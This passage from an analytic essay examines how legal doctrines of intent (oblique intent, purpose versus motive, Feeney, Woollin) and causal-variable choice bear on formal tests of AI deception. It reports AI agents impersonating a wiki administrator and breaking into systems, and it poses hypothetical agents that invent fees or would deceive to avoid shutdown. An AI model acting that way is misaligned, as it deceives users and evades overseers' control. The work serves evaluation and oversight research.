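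Randomly assigning auditors from a common pool would reduce their incentive to clear an AI of deception, but the scheme would also need a rule for who supplies the causal model. If the developer supplies a finished model and the auditor only does the calculation, random assignment changes very little.

### Whose intention "unintended" denies

Developers already make public statements about intent without any formal test. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about actions its model Claude had taken on real websites. "Unintended" could mean that Anthropic did not design Claude to act that way, that the employee who gave it the task did not want that result, or that Claude did not act in order to bring the result about. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. Training records can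 show what the designers wanted, and a prompt can show what the employee asked for, but neither shows what Claude would have done if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a system that gets round a restriction to finish a task may count as intending to do so, just as their coffee robot intends to resist being switched off. Everyone at the company could still truthfully call the same action unintended, meaning that none of them intended it.

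The word "rogue", which critics and journalists often use, can mislead in the other direction. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody objects that it treats software as a person and obscures the issues that matter. In one of his examples, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. Some of them made edits under a name that looked like an administrator's but had a nearly identical Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e". The investigators Moody quotes say the reasons for this are unknown. According to Moody, OpenAI appears to have known about the episode for many months before it became public.

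Outside investigators can change the public account of such an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, and METR published its own investigation in August. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that what emerged that month was much worse than OpenAI's first announcements implied. They campaign against building superhuman AI, so they too have a stake in that comparison.

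A formal test might settle part of the wiki case. An auditor could rebuild the wiki, guarantee that every edit would stay up, and see whether the agents still used the administrator's name. If they stopped, keeping the edits up was a reason for the impersonation. OpenAI would have to supply the agents and the logs, and someone would still have to decide how to describe the outcome the agents were pursuing. The same edit could be described as keeping the messages up, which sounds like routine maintenance, or as making the site's users think an administrator wrote them, which sounds like deception.

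## How courts choose the description under which intent is judged

"Keeping the messages up" and "impersonating an administrator" can both accurately describe the same edit. Criminal courts have had to choose between such descriptions for much longer than AI evaluators have. A defendant usually offers an innocent description of what he meant to do and the prosecutor a damning one, and both may be true. Courts have developed rules about which description counts, and some of those rules could help whoever chooses the variables in a formal test of deception.

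### One act under several descriptions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an act is intentional under some descriptions and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* gives the example of a man at a pump who is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, and making a funny shadow on the rock behind him. These are three descriptions of the same movements, but he may be pumping water intentionally without making the shadow intentionally.

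To tell under which descriptions the man's action is intentional, Anscombe would ask him why he is doing it. If he answers that he didn't know he was making a shadow, he wasn't making it intentionally. If he answers that he is moving his arm because he is pumping water to the house, he has ordered those two descriptions from means to end.

In a causal model, the variables serve as descriptions. A modeller who includes the water but not the shadow has decided which descriptions the test covers. The modeller can also make a mistake that doesn't arise in ordinary speech, by treating two descriptions of one event as two events with a causal arrow between them. Moving the pump handle causes water to flow, but "sending the user a message" doesn't cause "telling the user something false" if both describe the same message.

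Anscombe didn't think people could choose the description of their own acts. She ridiculed the idea that a bomber could avoid intending to kill civilians by telling himself that he was aiming at something else. In her view, President Truman chose the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a means of ending the war, whatever he was thinking at the time. By the same reasoning, an AI system doesn't determine what it intends by writing down a harmless aim before it answers.

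Anscombe defended the Catholic position that couples may avoid pregnancy by timing intercourse but not by using contraception, arguing that only contraception changes what kind of act the intercourse is. Bernard Williams and Michael Tanner replied that couples using either method take steps to make intercourse infertile, and accused her of picking the descriptions that gave the outcome she wanted. Her theory explains why the description matters, but people who accept it can still disagree about which description to use.

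### Fixing the description before the act

Criminal law deals with much of this problem by having a legislature write the description before anyone commits the act. Many US states have adapted the *Model Penal Code*, a template from the American Law Institute. Under section 2.02, a person is generally guilty only if he acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, as the offence requires, with respect to each material element. According to England's *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), these provisions have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code.

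Suppose the offence is knowingly selling a stolen car. The prosecutor has to prove that the defendant knew he was selling a car and knew it was stolen. The defendant can truthfully say that he was helping a friend, but the offence doesn't mention that, so the court still has to decide whether he knew he was selling a stolen car. For the same reason, the prosecutor can't get a conviction by describing the sale as support for organised crime.

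This method also allows a different mental state for each element. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives the four elements of deceit, the civil wrong closest to AI deception. The speaker states something as fact, knows that it is false, and intends the listener to act on it, and the listener does so and suffers a loss. The speaker must intend the listener to act, but need only know that the statement is false.

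The 2023 definition of deception by Ward and colleagues has a similar structure. The signaller must intend to cause the target's decision and must not share the target's false belief. A developer therefore gains nothing under that definition by arguing that an assistant wanted its user to "accept the answer" and not to "hold a false belief", because the definition requires neither intention. The legal test is narrower because it also requires knowledge of the falsehood and a loss.

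Even when the offence fixes the description, courts usually take the facts as the defendant believed them to be. In *Taaffe* (1984), one of Ashton's examples, a man smuggled cannabis into Britain, believing that it was currency and that importing currency was a crime. Importing currency was legal, so he was not guilty. He is in the same position as Louis, who ran over his uncle without knowing who it was. Evaluators of AI could do the same, taking the facts from the system's own view of the world and the categories from a published rule.

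Intentions can also be conditional. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a carjacker argued that he had not intended to harm drivers, because he would have harmed them only if they refused to hand over their keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, though Ashton notes that other courts have accepted similar ones. An AI system that would deceive its users only if they tried to shut it down has a conditional intention, and an evaluator who never creates that situation will miss it.

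### Separating purpose from motive

Defendants often point to a good reason for what they did. In *R v Steane* (1947), a British actor who had broadcast for the Nazis from Berlin said they had threatened him and his family. Prosecutors charged him with doing acts likely to assist the enemy, with intent to assist the enemy. The appeal court quashed his conviction because the trial judge had misdirected the jury. The prosecution had to prove the intent, and the jury could have concluded that Steane acted only to save his family.

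The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, was less receptive in *Chandler and Others v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1962). Six anti-nuclear campaigners had planned to enter an air force base and stop aircraft from taking off for about six hours. The offence was entering such a place "for any purpose prejudicial to the safety or interests of the State". The campaigners argued that their purpose was nuclear disarmament, which would benefit the country. Lord Reid replied that a person can have two purposes and the statute covered either. Lord Radcliffe regarded disarmament as their motive and the obstruction as their purpose.

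Steane and the campaigners both did something the law prohibited as a means to a more sympathetic end. The different wording of the offences explains part of the difference in outcome, but under the formal test of intention, much also depends on the causal model.

Suppose Steane valued his family's safety at 10 and broadcasting itself at −1, so that broadcasting to protect them was worth 9 and refusing was worth 0. Now suppose the enemy would have got the same help even if he had refused. If the Nazis were rewarding his obedience, refusing would still have left his family unprotected and been worth 0, so assisting the enemy was a side effect. If they cared only about the help, his family would have been safe anyway. Refusing would then have been worth 10, more than broadcasting, so he intended to assist the enemy.

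The same numbers give an odd result for the campaigners. Suppose publicity was worth 10 to them and protesting itself was worth −1. If grounded aircraft attract publicity whatever the cause, then staying at home is worth 10 once the grounding is guaranteed, and under the test the campaigners intended to ground the aircraft. More realistically, nobody would report on aircraft grounded by fog. Staying at home is then worth 0 even if the grounding is guaranteed, and the test treats the grounding as a side effect, although it was central to the plan. To get the court's answer, the modeller would need a variable for "aircraft grounded by protesters". The court had no such difficulty, because the campaigners had written in their own circular that they intended to ground all aircraft.

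The judges disagreed about how to describe a simpler case, in which a man runs onto an airfield to stop a plane because he knows it is carrying a time bomb. Lord Radcliffe thought him innocent because his direct purpose was to prevent a disaster and the obstruction was only a means. Lord Devlin objected that this confused purpose with motive, just as the campaigners had. He would have counted the obstruction as a purpose and then asked whether, given all its consequences, it harmed the state.

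Lord Devlin also explained that purpose could not mean only a person's main aim, because a spy could then escape conviction by showing that he only wanted money. A developer who argues that a system lied only to earn its reward offers the same defence.

More than sixty years later, the Court of Appeal, in *Katrin Ivanova & Ors v R* (2024), applied *Chandler* to six Bulgarians accused of spying for Russia. Their lawyers argued that the prosecution had to prove that the defendants meant to harm Britain. The court held that the prosecution had to identify one purpose that a defendant really had, and the jury then had to decide objectively whether that purpose was prejudicial to the state. It held that *Chandler* was binding and rejected the academic criticism of it.

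A court can choose the right description of an act and still get the facts wrong. *New Light on Steane's Case* (Rubin, 2003) presents evidence, some of it from the security service MI5, that casts serious doubt on Steane's account. If he broadcast willingly, the appeal court may have stated the right rule but cleared a guilty man.

### Results that someone foresees as certain

If only purposes counted, people could escape responsibility for terrible side effects. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) shows this with an example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The owner of a plane puts a bomb on it to collect the insurance, knowing that an explosion will kill everyone on board.

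Ashton applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test. The insurance is worth 100 to the owner, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths subtract some amount *k*, so planting the bomb is worth 100 − *k*. If the payout were guaranteed, shopping would be worth 101, which is more than planting the bomb, so he intended to get the money. If only the deaths were guaranteed, shopping would be worth 1 − *k*, which is less than planting the bomb, so under the test the deaths are a side effect.

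English law fills this gap with oblique intent, which covers results that a person did not aim at but knew were practically certain. In the leading case, *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), the defendant lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the child seriously. The judge told the jury that they could find intent if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords replaced his murder conviction with manslaughter because that phrase did not clearly separate intention from recklessness.

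*Nedrick* (1986) set out the correct direction to jurors. If the defendant's purpose was not to kill or seriously injure, they may find that he intended that result only if it was virtually certain to follow from his actions and he knew this. Lawyers still disagree about whether such knowledge is a form of intent or only evidence from which a jury may find it.

Courts took decades to settle on this threshold. In 1960, the House of Lords held that a defendant could be treated as foreseeing whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen, and Parliament reversed that rule in 1967. In *Hyam* (1975), a woman set fire to her rival's house and killed the rival's children. The House of Lords upheld her murder conviction by three votes to two, but the three judges in the majority each used a different threshold. Nedrick did almost the same thing, pouring paraffin through a front door and starting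 a fire that killed a child, but the Court of Appeal replaced his murder conviction with manslaughter.

Ashton adapts the idea for algorithms. A side effect counts as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold, either given the action or given that the intended outcome has occurred. The second condition covers cases like a bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding, where the passengers will probably survive but are almost certain to die if the owner's plan succeeds.

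This would prevent a developer from using several modelling choices to get an acquittal. Once the system has some intended outcome, the test for side effects doesn't use its utilities or a reference set. In the war game with a reward for defending, including the reward in the signaller's utility made preventing the attack a side effect by a margin of 0.05. Because the target never attacks a signaller that defends, the signaller would obliquely intend to prevent the attack however the modeller handled the reward. Similarly, the assistant whose flattering answer pleases users only through its tone would obliquely intend them to believe the answer if it is virtually certain that they will.

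The definition may cover too much. Ashton notes that, under it, the bomber also obliquely intends not to go shopping. More seriously, an assistant that gives a correct answer, knowing that a confused user will certainly misread it, would obliquely intend the misunderstanding.

Oblique intent also gives the modeller a new choice of description. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 independent conversations, each with a 0.01% chance of misleading the user. The chance that it will mislead at least one user is about 99.995%. A critic would therefore choose the description "some user will believe something false", which is virtually certain, while a developer would choose "this user will believe something false", which is very unlikely.

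### "Because of" and "in spite of"

US constitutional law on discrimination uses a narrower test. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans absolute preference for many state jobs. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score on one exam but was ranked behind five male veterans. The legislature must have known that the law would exclude many women, but the court upheld the law. To show a discriminatory purpose, Feeney had to prove that the legislature chose the law at least partly "because of" its effect on women, and not merely "in spite of" it.

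Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's inequality is nearly the same test as the one in *Feeney*, because under it an outcome is intended only if it gave the agent a reason to act. Under a rule like the one in *Woollin*, foresight of the exclusion in *Feeney* could have been enough to establish intent. The choice between the two rules can therefore decide a case even when everyone agrees on the causal model.

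Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought the court should look at how inevitable the harm was and what else the legislature could have done, such as giving veterans extra points instead of absolute preference. He would have required the state to show that sex had played no part in its choice.

For deception, the wider rule has more support in existing law. Ashton cites the view that oblique intention is enough for civil deceit, under which a speaker is liable if he knows the listener will almost certainly act on the false statement. Courts have reasons to be more cautious about legislation, since nearly every law has foreseeable effects on some group. A developer that wants to use the narrower rule for a chatbot should have to explain why the chatbot's statements are more like legislation than like a salesman's claims.

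### How broadly to describe a harm

Negligence law doesn't require intent, but a defendant is usually liable only for kinds of harm he could have foreseen, so the description of the harm matters here too. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because a lamp might foreseeably burn a child and the explosion was only an unusual way for that to happen.

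In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), someone knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later, the liquid erupted and burned a worker. A splash from the falling cover was foreseeable, but nobody then knew that heat would make the material react and cause an eruption. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable, because the eruption was a different kind of accident from a splash.

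In both cases, each side could have used a description that favoured it. The lamp injury was foreseeable as "a burn from a lamp" but not as "a paraffin explosion", and the vat injury was foreseeable as "a burn from hot liquid after the cover fell in" but not as "a chemical eruption". A judge can distinguish the cases by pointing out that the lamp was a known source of danger whereas the asbestos cement cover seemed harmless, but that argument depends on focusing on the cover rather than the vat.

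A broader description can never make an outcome less probable, because it includes every way the narrower one could come true. This affects any test with a probability threshold, including oblique intent. For example, "the user believes something false about her medication" may meet a threshold that "the user believes this false dose is safe" does not. An evaluator who reports that a harm was virtually certain should therefore also report how the probability changes under narrower descriptions.

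### The case that courts choose without giving reasons

The legal scholar Mark Kelman argued in *Interpretive Construction in the Substantive Criminal Law* (1981) that courts settle many cases by choosing how far back in time to look and how broadly to describe the defendant's intent. They make these choices before their stated reasoning begins, usually without defending them, and the arguments that follow seem to lead logically to the result.

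In *Martin v. State* (1944), police arrested a drunk man at his home and took him onto a public highway, and prosecutors charged him with being drunk in public. An Alabama court reversed his conviction because he had not gone onto the highway voluntarily. In *People v. Decina* (1956), a driver had an epileptic seizure and killed four children. He had no control over the car during the seizure, but New York's highest court allowed the prosecution because he had chosen to drive knowing he was subject to seizures. The *Decina* court looked back to an earlier choice, while the *Martin* court did not ask whether the man had done anything at home that made his arrest likely.

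How broadly a court describes the defendant's intent can have the same effect. In *R v Prince* (1875), a man took a girl under sixteen from her father, reasonably believing that she was eighteen. He meant to take a girl from her father without permission, but not to take one under sixteen. The court upheld his conviction.

In *Act and Crime* (1993), the philosopher of law Michael Moore replied to the argument about time by saying that a court doesn't need to choose a period. It should ask whether the defendant, at any time, voluntarily did something that caused the prohibited result while in the required state of mind. Decina did so when he started driving. Martin would be guilty too if prosecutors could show that an earlier act of his met the same conditions.

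Moore's approach is useful for AI, where several decisions lead up to each answer. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Ashton discusses, trading programs made cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. The Singapore court had to decide whether the party that benefited had known of the other side's mistake. Because the programs were deterministic, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the relevant code, months earlier. With a system that learns, an evaluator could examine the choice of training data, the decision to release the system, or the answer itself. Following Moore, the evaluator would check all of them and not stop at the first innocent one.

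Moore's reply doesn't address how broadly to describe intent, so that part of Kelman's criticism stands. Kelman's examples show that choices made without argument can decide hard cases, but not how often they do. In an ordinary shoplifting case, the definition of theft allows few competing descriptions. Formal tests of deception have no settled definition to limit the descriptions in this way, so his criticism probably applies to them more strongly than to most criminal trials.

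### The problem of closeness

Even a precise description can let someone avoid responsibility by dividing an act too finely. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot imagined cavers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the mouth of the cave. They have a stick of dynamite, and might say that they intend only to blow him into small pieces and that his death is an unfortunate side effect. Foot thought this ridiculous and suggested that a result very close to what someone aims at should count as part of the aim, though it is difficult to specify how close it must be.

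Jonathan Bennett made the problem harder with the example of a pilot who bombs civilians to demoralise the enemy. The pilot needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, and would not mind if they then came back to life. Their actual deaths therefore seem to be a side effect. The formal test gives the same result if the modeller uses separate variables for "seem dead" and "are dead".

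Philosophers have proposed several solutions. William FitzPatrick (2006) argues that an agent cannot separate an outcome from the harm it constitutes. When a man is blown to pieces, that is what his death consists of, not the cause of a separate event. This gives causal modellers a reason to use one variable where no intervention could separate two. Accepting a false answer as true means holding a false belief, so an assistant could not intend the acceptance without intending the false belief.

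Warren Quinn (1989) asked instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves its purpose. The cavers' plan works by doing something to the man's body, so it doesn't matter whether they also aim at his death. An assistant that benefits from a user's reliance on a false answer also uses the user, whether or not it has any interest in the answer being false. Honest persuasion also works through what people believe, so an evaluator using Quinn's approach would still need separate evidence that the system did not believe what it said.

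John Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle (2001) accept the narrow view of intention, even where most people find it strange. They argue that causing a foreseen death can still be seriously unjust. Someone applying this view to AI would concede that a system did not intend to deceive, but would hold the developer responsible on some other ground.

Oblique intent lets courts avoid much of this debate. The cavers know that the explosion is virtually certain to kill the man, so a jury could find that they intended his death without deciding how close it was to their aim. Oblique intent doesn't help when the harm is close to the aim but uncertain.

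### Deception without intent

Consumer protection law often doesn't consider intent. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. The company's knowledge can still matter for some financial penalties.

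These rules can give different verdicts on the same conduct. In the table's example, an assistant knows that users are virtually certain to believe a false answer, but it gains only from the answer's pleasant tone, which is a separate variable in the model.

| Rule | What it asks about the false belief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test | Was it a reason for the answer? | Not intended |
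| *Feeney* | Did the assistant answer "because of" it? | Not intended |
| *Model Penal Code*, "knowingly" | Was the assistant aware that it was practically certain? | Requirement met |
| *Woollin* | Was it virtually certain, and did the assistant know? | Jury may find intent |
| Federal Trade Commission | Is the answer likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material? | Probably deceptive |

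The Commission's standard has clear advantages for evaluating chatbots. A tester can show the answers to a sample of users and measure what they come to believe, without knowing anything about the system's aims. Because the standard uses no reference set, the developer can't escape it by redrawing one.

Someone still has to decide what claim an answer makes, which consumers to test and what counts as reasonable. When a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or people who are ill, the Commission judges it from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. A developer could still prefer to test its chatbot on experts, while a critic could prefer to test it on the people most likely to misunderstand it.

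The standard also can't distinguish a system that makes honest mistakes from one that misleads people to achieve a goal. The difference matters little to a consumer who needs a refund, but much more to someone deciding whether to give the system access to important records, because a system that deceives for a reason may do so again whenever that reason applies.

### What evaluators of AI can borrow

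Courts have had to infer people's intent without observing it directly. The trial judge in *Moloney* (1985) told the jury that they couldn't take off the top of a man's head and look at his intent. Ashton considers this a major difference between people and algorithms, since investigators with access can inspect what an algorithm predicted. But access doesn't guarantee a clear answer, because some algorithms learn which actions earn rewards without explicitly predicting the results, and a language model's beliefs can change with the wording of a prompt.

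Jurors also have an advantage over AI evaluators because they know what people generally understand. They can reject a defendant's claim that he didn't realise a fire might hurt someone. Ashton points out that we can't assume an algorithm has the same common sense. An evaluator therefore has to test whether a system foresaw that its answer would mislead, even when any adult would have foreseen it.

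Evaluators of AI deception would have to change the criminal burden of proof before using it. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove intent, and a reasonable doubt leads to an acquittal. If evaluators cleared a system whenever one reasonable causal model implied no deception, a developer would need to find only one such model. Condemning a system whenever one reasonable model implied deception would give critics the same advantage.

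The criminal standard of proof is high partly because a conviction can send a person to prison. A finding that delays a product's release has less serious consequences, so it could require less proof. The law also sometimes shifts the burden of proof to the defendant. Under the Official Secrets Act 1911, which applied in *Chandler* and *Ivanova*, someone who passed on certain information about a prohibited place without lawful authority had to prove that his purpose was not prejudicial. There is a similar case for making the developer disprove intent if it alone holds the training records and logs and the evaluator has first produced evidence of deception.

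Appeals are easier to carry over to formal tests of deception. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, but the House of Lords could correct the one in *Woollin* because the judge's exact words were recorded. A formal test can leave a fuller record, including every variable, alternative and payoff. A reviewer could accept the experimental results, change one disputed variable and recalculate the verdict in minutes. But someone needs the authority to order a correction, and no tribunal hears appeals from these tests.

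Precedent would make it harder for parties to change their descriptions from case to case. A developer that won an acquittal by merging two variables would have to accept the same merger when it accused a competitor. But precedents can preserve mistakes, as English courts found with the law of murder, and a ruling about one chatbot may not suit a later system with different abilities. Precedent also requires a court whose decisions others must follow. The Court of Appeal had to follow *Chandler* in 2024, but evaluators of AI systems are free to ignore earlier evaluators' choices of variables.

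## Setting standard variables for everyone

A government or an industry body could remove the freedom to choose variables by fixing one set for each kind of AI system, much as a legislature defines an offence before anyone commits it. Every evaluator would then start from the same causal model, and a developer could not get a favourable verdict by changing it. Nobody appears to have adopted such a set for deception.

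### What a standard set would contain

Suppose a broadband company uses an AI agent to deal with customers who want to cancel. The agent tells one customer that cancelling will cost £60. His contract has no such fee, but he believes the agent and stays. A draft standard for cancellation agents could specify the following.

| What the standard fixes | Entry for a cancellation agent |
|---|---|
| Proposition at issue | "This customer must pay a fee to cancel today", true or false according to the contract |
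| What the agent had access to | It read a contract with a fee, read one without a fee, or did not open the contract |
| Agent's answer | Fee, no fee, "I don't know", or no answer |
| Customer's belief, before and after the answer | Fee, no fee, or unsure |
| Customer's decision | Cancels, stays, or asks for a human |
| Outcomes the agent may be pursuing | The customer stays; the chat ends within five minutes |
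| Mediators between answer and decision | The customer's belief about the fee; whether cancelling seems like too much trouble |
| Reference set | The true answer to the same question |

Suppose the agent earns 1 if the customer stays and 0.5 if the chat ends within five minutes. After the false answer, 80% of customers stay and 90% of chats end in time. After the true answer, 30% of customers stay and 50% of chats end in time. The agent could also have told the truth and offered a discount, after which 85% of customers stay but only 20% of chats end in time. For simplicity, assume the length of the chat depends only on what the agent says.

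| Guaranteed outcome | False answer | True answer | True answer and discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Customer stays | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Chat ends in time | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.30 |
| Both | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The draft standard compares the false answer only with the plain true one. Guaranteeing only that the customer stays, or only that the chat is short, doesn't make the true answer as good as the false one, but guaranteeing both does, so the agent intended the customer to stay. A developer who left out the variable for the length of the chat would get the agent acquitted, because guaranteeing that the customer stays raises the value of the true answer only to 1.05. Adding the discount to the reference set would also lead to an acquittal, because a quick chat would then be a sufficient reason for the false answer and keeping the customer would be a side effect.

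The draft's reason for leaving out the discount is that the test should explain why the agent gave a false answer instead of a true one. A developer could object that the discount was a real option. Under a standard, a committee has to settle that objection with one decision for all developers, usually without knowing which of them it will help.

To test what the customer believes, an evaluator can compare his decision with those of similar customers who have seen proof that a fee does or doesn't apply. The standard has to specify in advance how to count customers who are unsure. To test what the agent believes, the evaluator can repeat the chat with a contract that contains the fee. If the agent claims a fee either way, then under the 2023 definition it does not believe what it says. An agent that never opened the contract could get the same result, so the draft also records what the agent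 had read.

### Grounds for defending a variable

A committee would have to justify these entries to people who would prefer others. Halpern and Hitchcock require a model to have enough variables to tell rival accounts apart. The developer might argue that the customer stayed because cancelling seemed like too much trouble, while a critic might argue that he stayed because he believed what he was told about the fee. The draft includes both mediators so that an evaluator can test which account is right, for example by giving the false answer to customers who know their contracts well.

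They also rule out variables that are logically linked. If Martha says "hello" loudly, she must have said "hello", so no intervention could produce the loud greeting without the greeting. For the same reason, a standard should not have separate variables for "the agent answered" and "the agent answered falsely". The draft instead uses one variable with four mutually exclusive values.

Events at different times need separate variables. In another of their examples, a man will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, he will start a fire himself. With a single variable for "forest fire", the fire would both prevent the trip and result from it. Similarly, a customer's belief can prompt the agent's answer and then change because of it, so the draft has one variable for the belief before the answer and another for the belief after it.

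The range of a variable has to cover the situations that matter to the dispute. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine soldiers who obey the major whenever a sergeant gives a conflicting order. A model in which each officer either orders a march or gives no order cannot represent conflicting orders, so it cannot show whom the soldiers obey. Similarly, a company may instruct an AI agent to keep customers while the agent's developer instructs it to be honest. The draft would need more variables to show which instruction the agent follows when the two conflict.

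Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven criteria that the philosopher James Woodward proposed in 2016 for models that aim to explain causes. In plain terms, a modeller should choose variables

1. that have a clear answer to what would happen if someone changed them;
2. whose changes have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest;
3. that someone could, in principle, change independently of the others;
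4. that satisfy the causal Markov condition, under which a variable's direct causes screen it off from everything except its own effects;
5. that make causal relationships as close to deterministic as possible;
6. whose relationships remain stable when background conditions change;
7. that produce a graph showing accurately what depends on what.

Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, illustrates ambiguous effects with cholesterol. One component of total cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and another lowers it, so the same total can be dangerous or fairly safe depending on the mixture. A trial that changes the total therefore can't clearly show its effect. "Customer satisfaction" is ambiguous in the same way in a deception test. A customer may be satisfied because he got what he wanted or because he liked the agent's manner, and guaranteeing his satisfaction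 could mean guaranteeing either one. Dong notes that a variable can suit one causal question and not another, so satisfaction might still be useful for predicting renewals.

These criteria exclude bad sets but may leave several good ones. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends an earlier result that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. This suggests that no set is uniquely correct. A standard set is therefore partly a convention, like a unit of measurement.

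Practical limits will narrow the choice further. Rice argues that scientists mostly choose from the variables that their data, measurements and methods allow, a constraint he calls the "tyranny of availability". The company's software already records how long each chat lasts, but someone has to interview customers to learn what they believed, so a committee will be tempted to leave belief out. Without that variable, the test could not distinguish deceiving customers from making it tedious for them to leave.

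### Defining variables in words

The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* (2026) argues that no formal method can choose or validate variables, so researchers should aim for variables that are subjective but reproducible. It proposes that they describe each variable in ordinary language, have a language model judge whether a text fits the description, and check the judgements by hand. Anyone who disagrees with a variable can go through a hundred samples and refine the description. The essay also recommends that researchers publish how they labelled the samples, which it calls arguably more valuable than publishing their code.

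A small change in wording can define a different variable. The essay distinguishes "helpfulness" from helpfulness that doesn't increase the provider's legal liability. For the cancellation agent, a description might read "the agent states or clearly implies that this customer would have to pay to cancel". Without "or clearly implies", the judge could decide not to count a remark such as "I'd hate to see you lose £60".

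A hundred samples may be too few when the conduct is rare. Suppose the agent invents a fee in 2% of 10,000 chats, and the judge correctly labels 95% of the chats with an invented fee and 95% of those without one. The judge flags 190 of the 200 real cases and 490 of the other 9,800 chats, so 72% of its flags are wrong. A random sample of a hundred chats would contain only about two real cases, so people should check flagged and unflagged chats separately.

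The choice of judge also affects the result, as it did in Microsoft's audit. A standard would have to name a specific model version as the judge. When that version became unavailable, someone would have to check whether its replacement applied the descriptions in the same way.

Language models can also carry out interventions by rewriting a text to change one attribute. The rewrite usually changes other things too, such as length or polish. The essay describes a method called RATE, which corrects for this by rewriting each text a second time to change the attribute back. Both rewrites then contain the model's unintended changes, so comparing them isolates the attribute better than comparing a rewrite with the original. RATE might have helped in the GPT-4 translation trial.

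### Looking for the variables inside the system

People would have less to argue about if an evaluator could look inside the agent and find the variables it actually uses. One approach is causal abstraction, which compares a neural network with a simpler algorithm, such as "check the contract, then state the fee". Researchers run the network on two inputs, take the internal activity thought to represent one step of the algorithm in the second run, and copy it into the first. If the output changes as it would in the algorithm, they count that as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Since networks usually spread information across many neurons, researchers first need a mapping from the neurons' activity to candidate variables.

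Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes empty if the mapping can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task then matches any network that solves it. They assume that

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer of the network keeps different inputs distinct;
- every layer can lead to every output;
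- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network does the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because the activity in each layer identifies the input. An unrestricted mapping can therefore implement the algorithm itself, whether or not the network does. It can act as a lookup table that recovers the input from the activity, computes what the algorithm would do with it, and selects activity that leads to the corresponding output.

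Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They gave small language models sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the models had to name the recipient. With flexible mappings, an algorithm for this task matched the models with 100% accuracy even when their parameters were still random and they could not do the task. With a flexible enough mapping, a critic could similarly find a variable for "there is no fee" in an agent that had never learned to read a contract, and a developer could find an innocent algorithm in an agent that lies.

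Restricting the mapping makes a match harder to get and therefore more informative. Linear mappings, which can rotate the space of neuron activity but not bend it, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's ability during training. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and some apparently don't always. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear mappings here but say they cannot formally justify the preference.

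Linear mappings can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched a language model for an absurd rule under which sentences about a man take a singular verb and sentences about a woman take a plural one. The model doesn't follow this rule, but a linear mapping made it look as if it did by joining a direction in the model's activity that distinguishes men from women to an unrelated direction that controls whether the verb is plural. An evaluator could make the same mistake by joining a direction that registers "no fee in the contract" to one that makes the agent mention fees, and reporting the combination as a mechanism for lying.

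The same paper gives a more plausible case, in which a model adds two-digit numbers and the mapping seems to find where the model carries the one. When the researchers removed that part of the model's activity, its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed that part, but the researchers caution that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

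A better test of a mapping is whether it works on new cases. In the mango experiment, flexible mappings failed on names that had not appeared in training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that a network may technically implement an algorithm under a contrived mapping, but argues that this claim explains little unless it predicts behaviour in new situations. For example, if we think a child compares two pairs of pictures to judge whether they show the same relation, we should expect her to succeed with arrows as well as faces.

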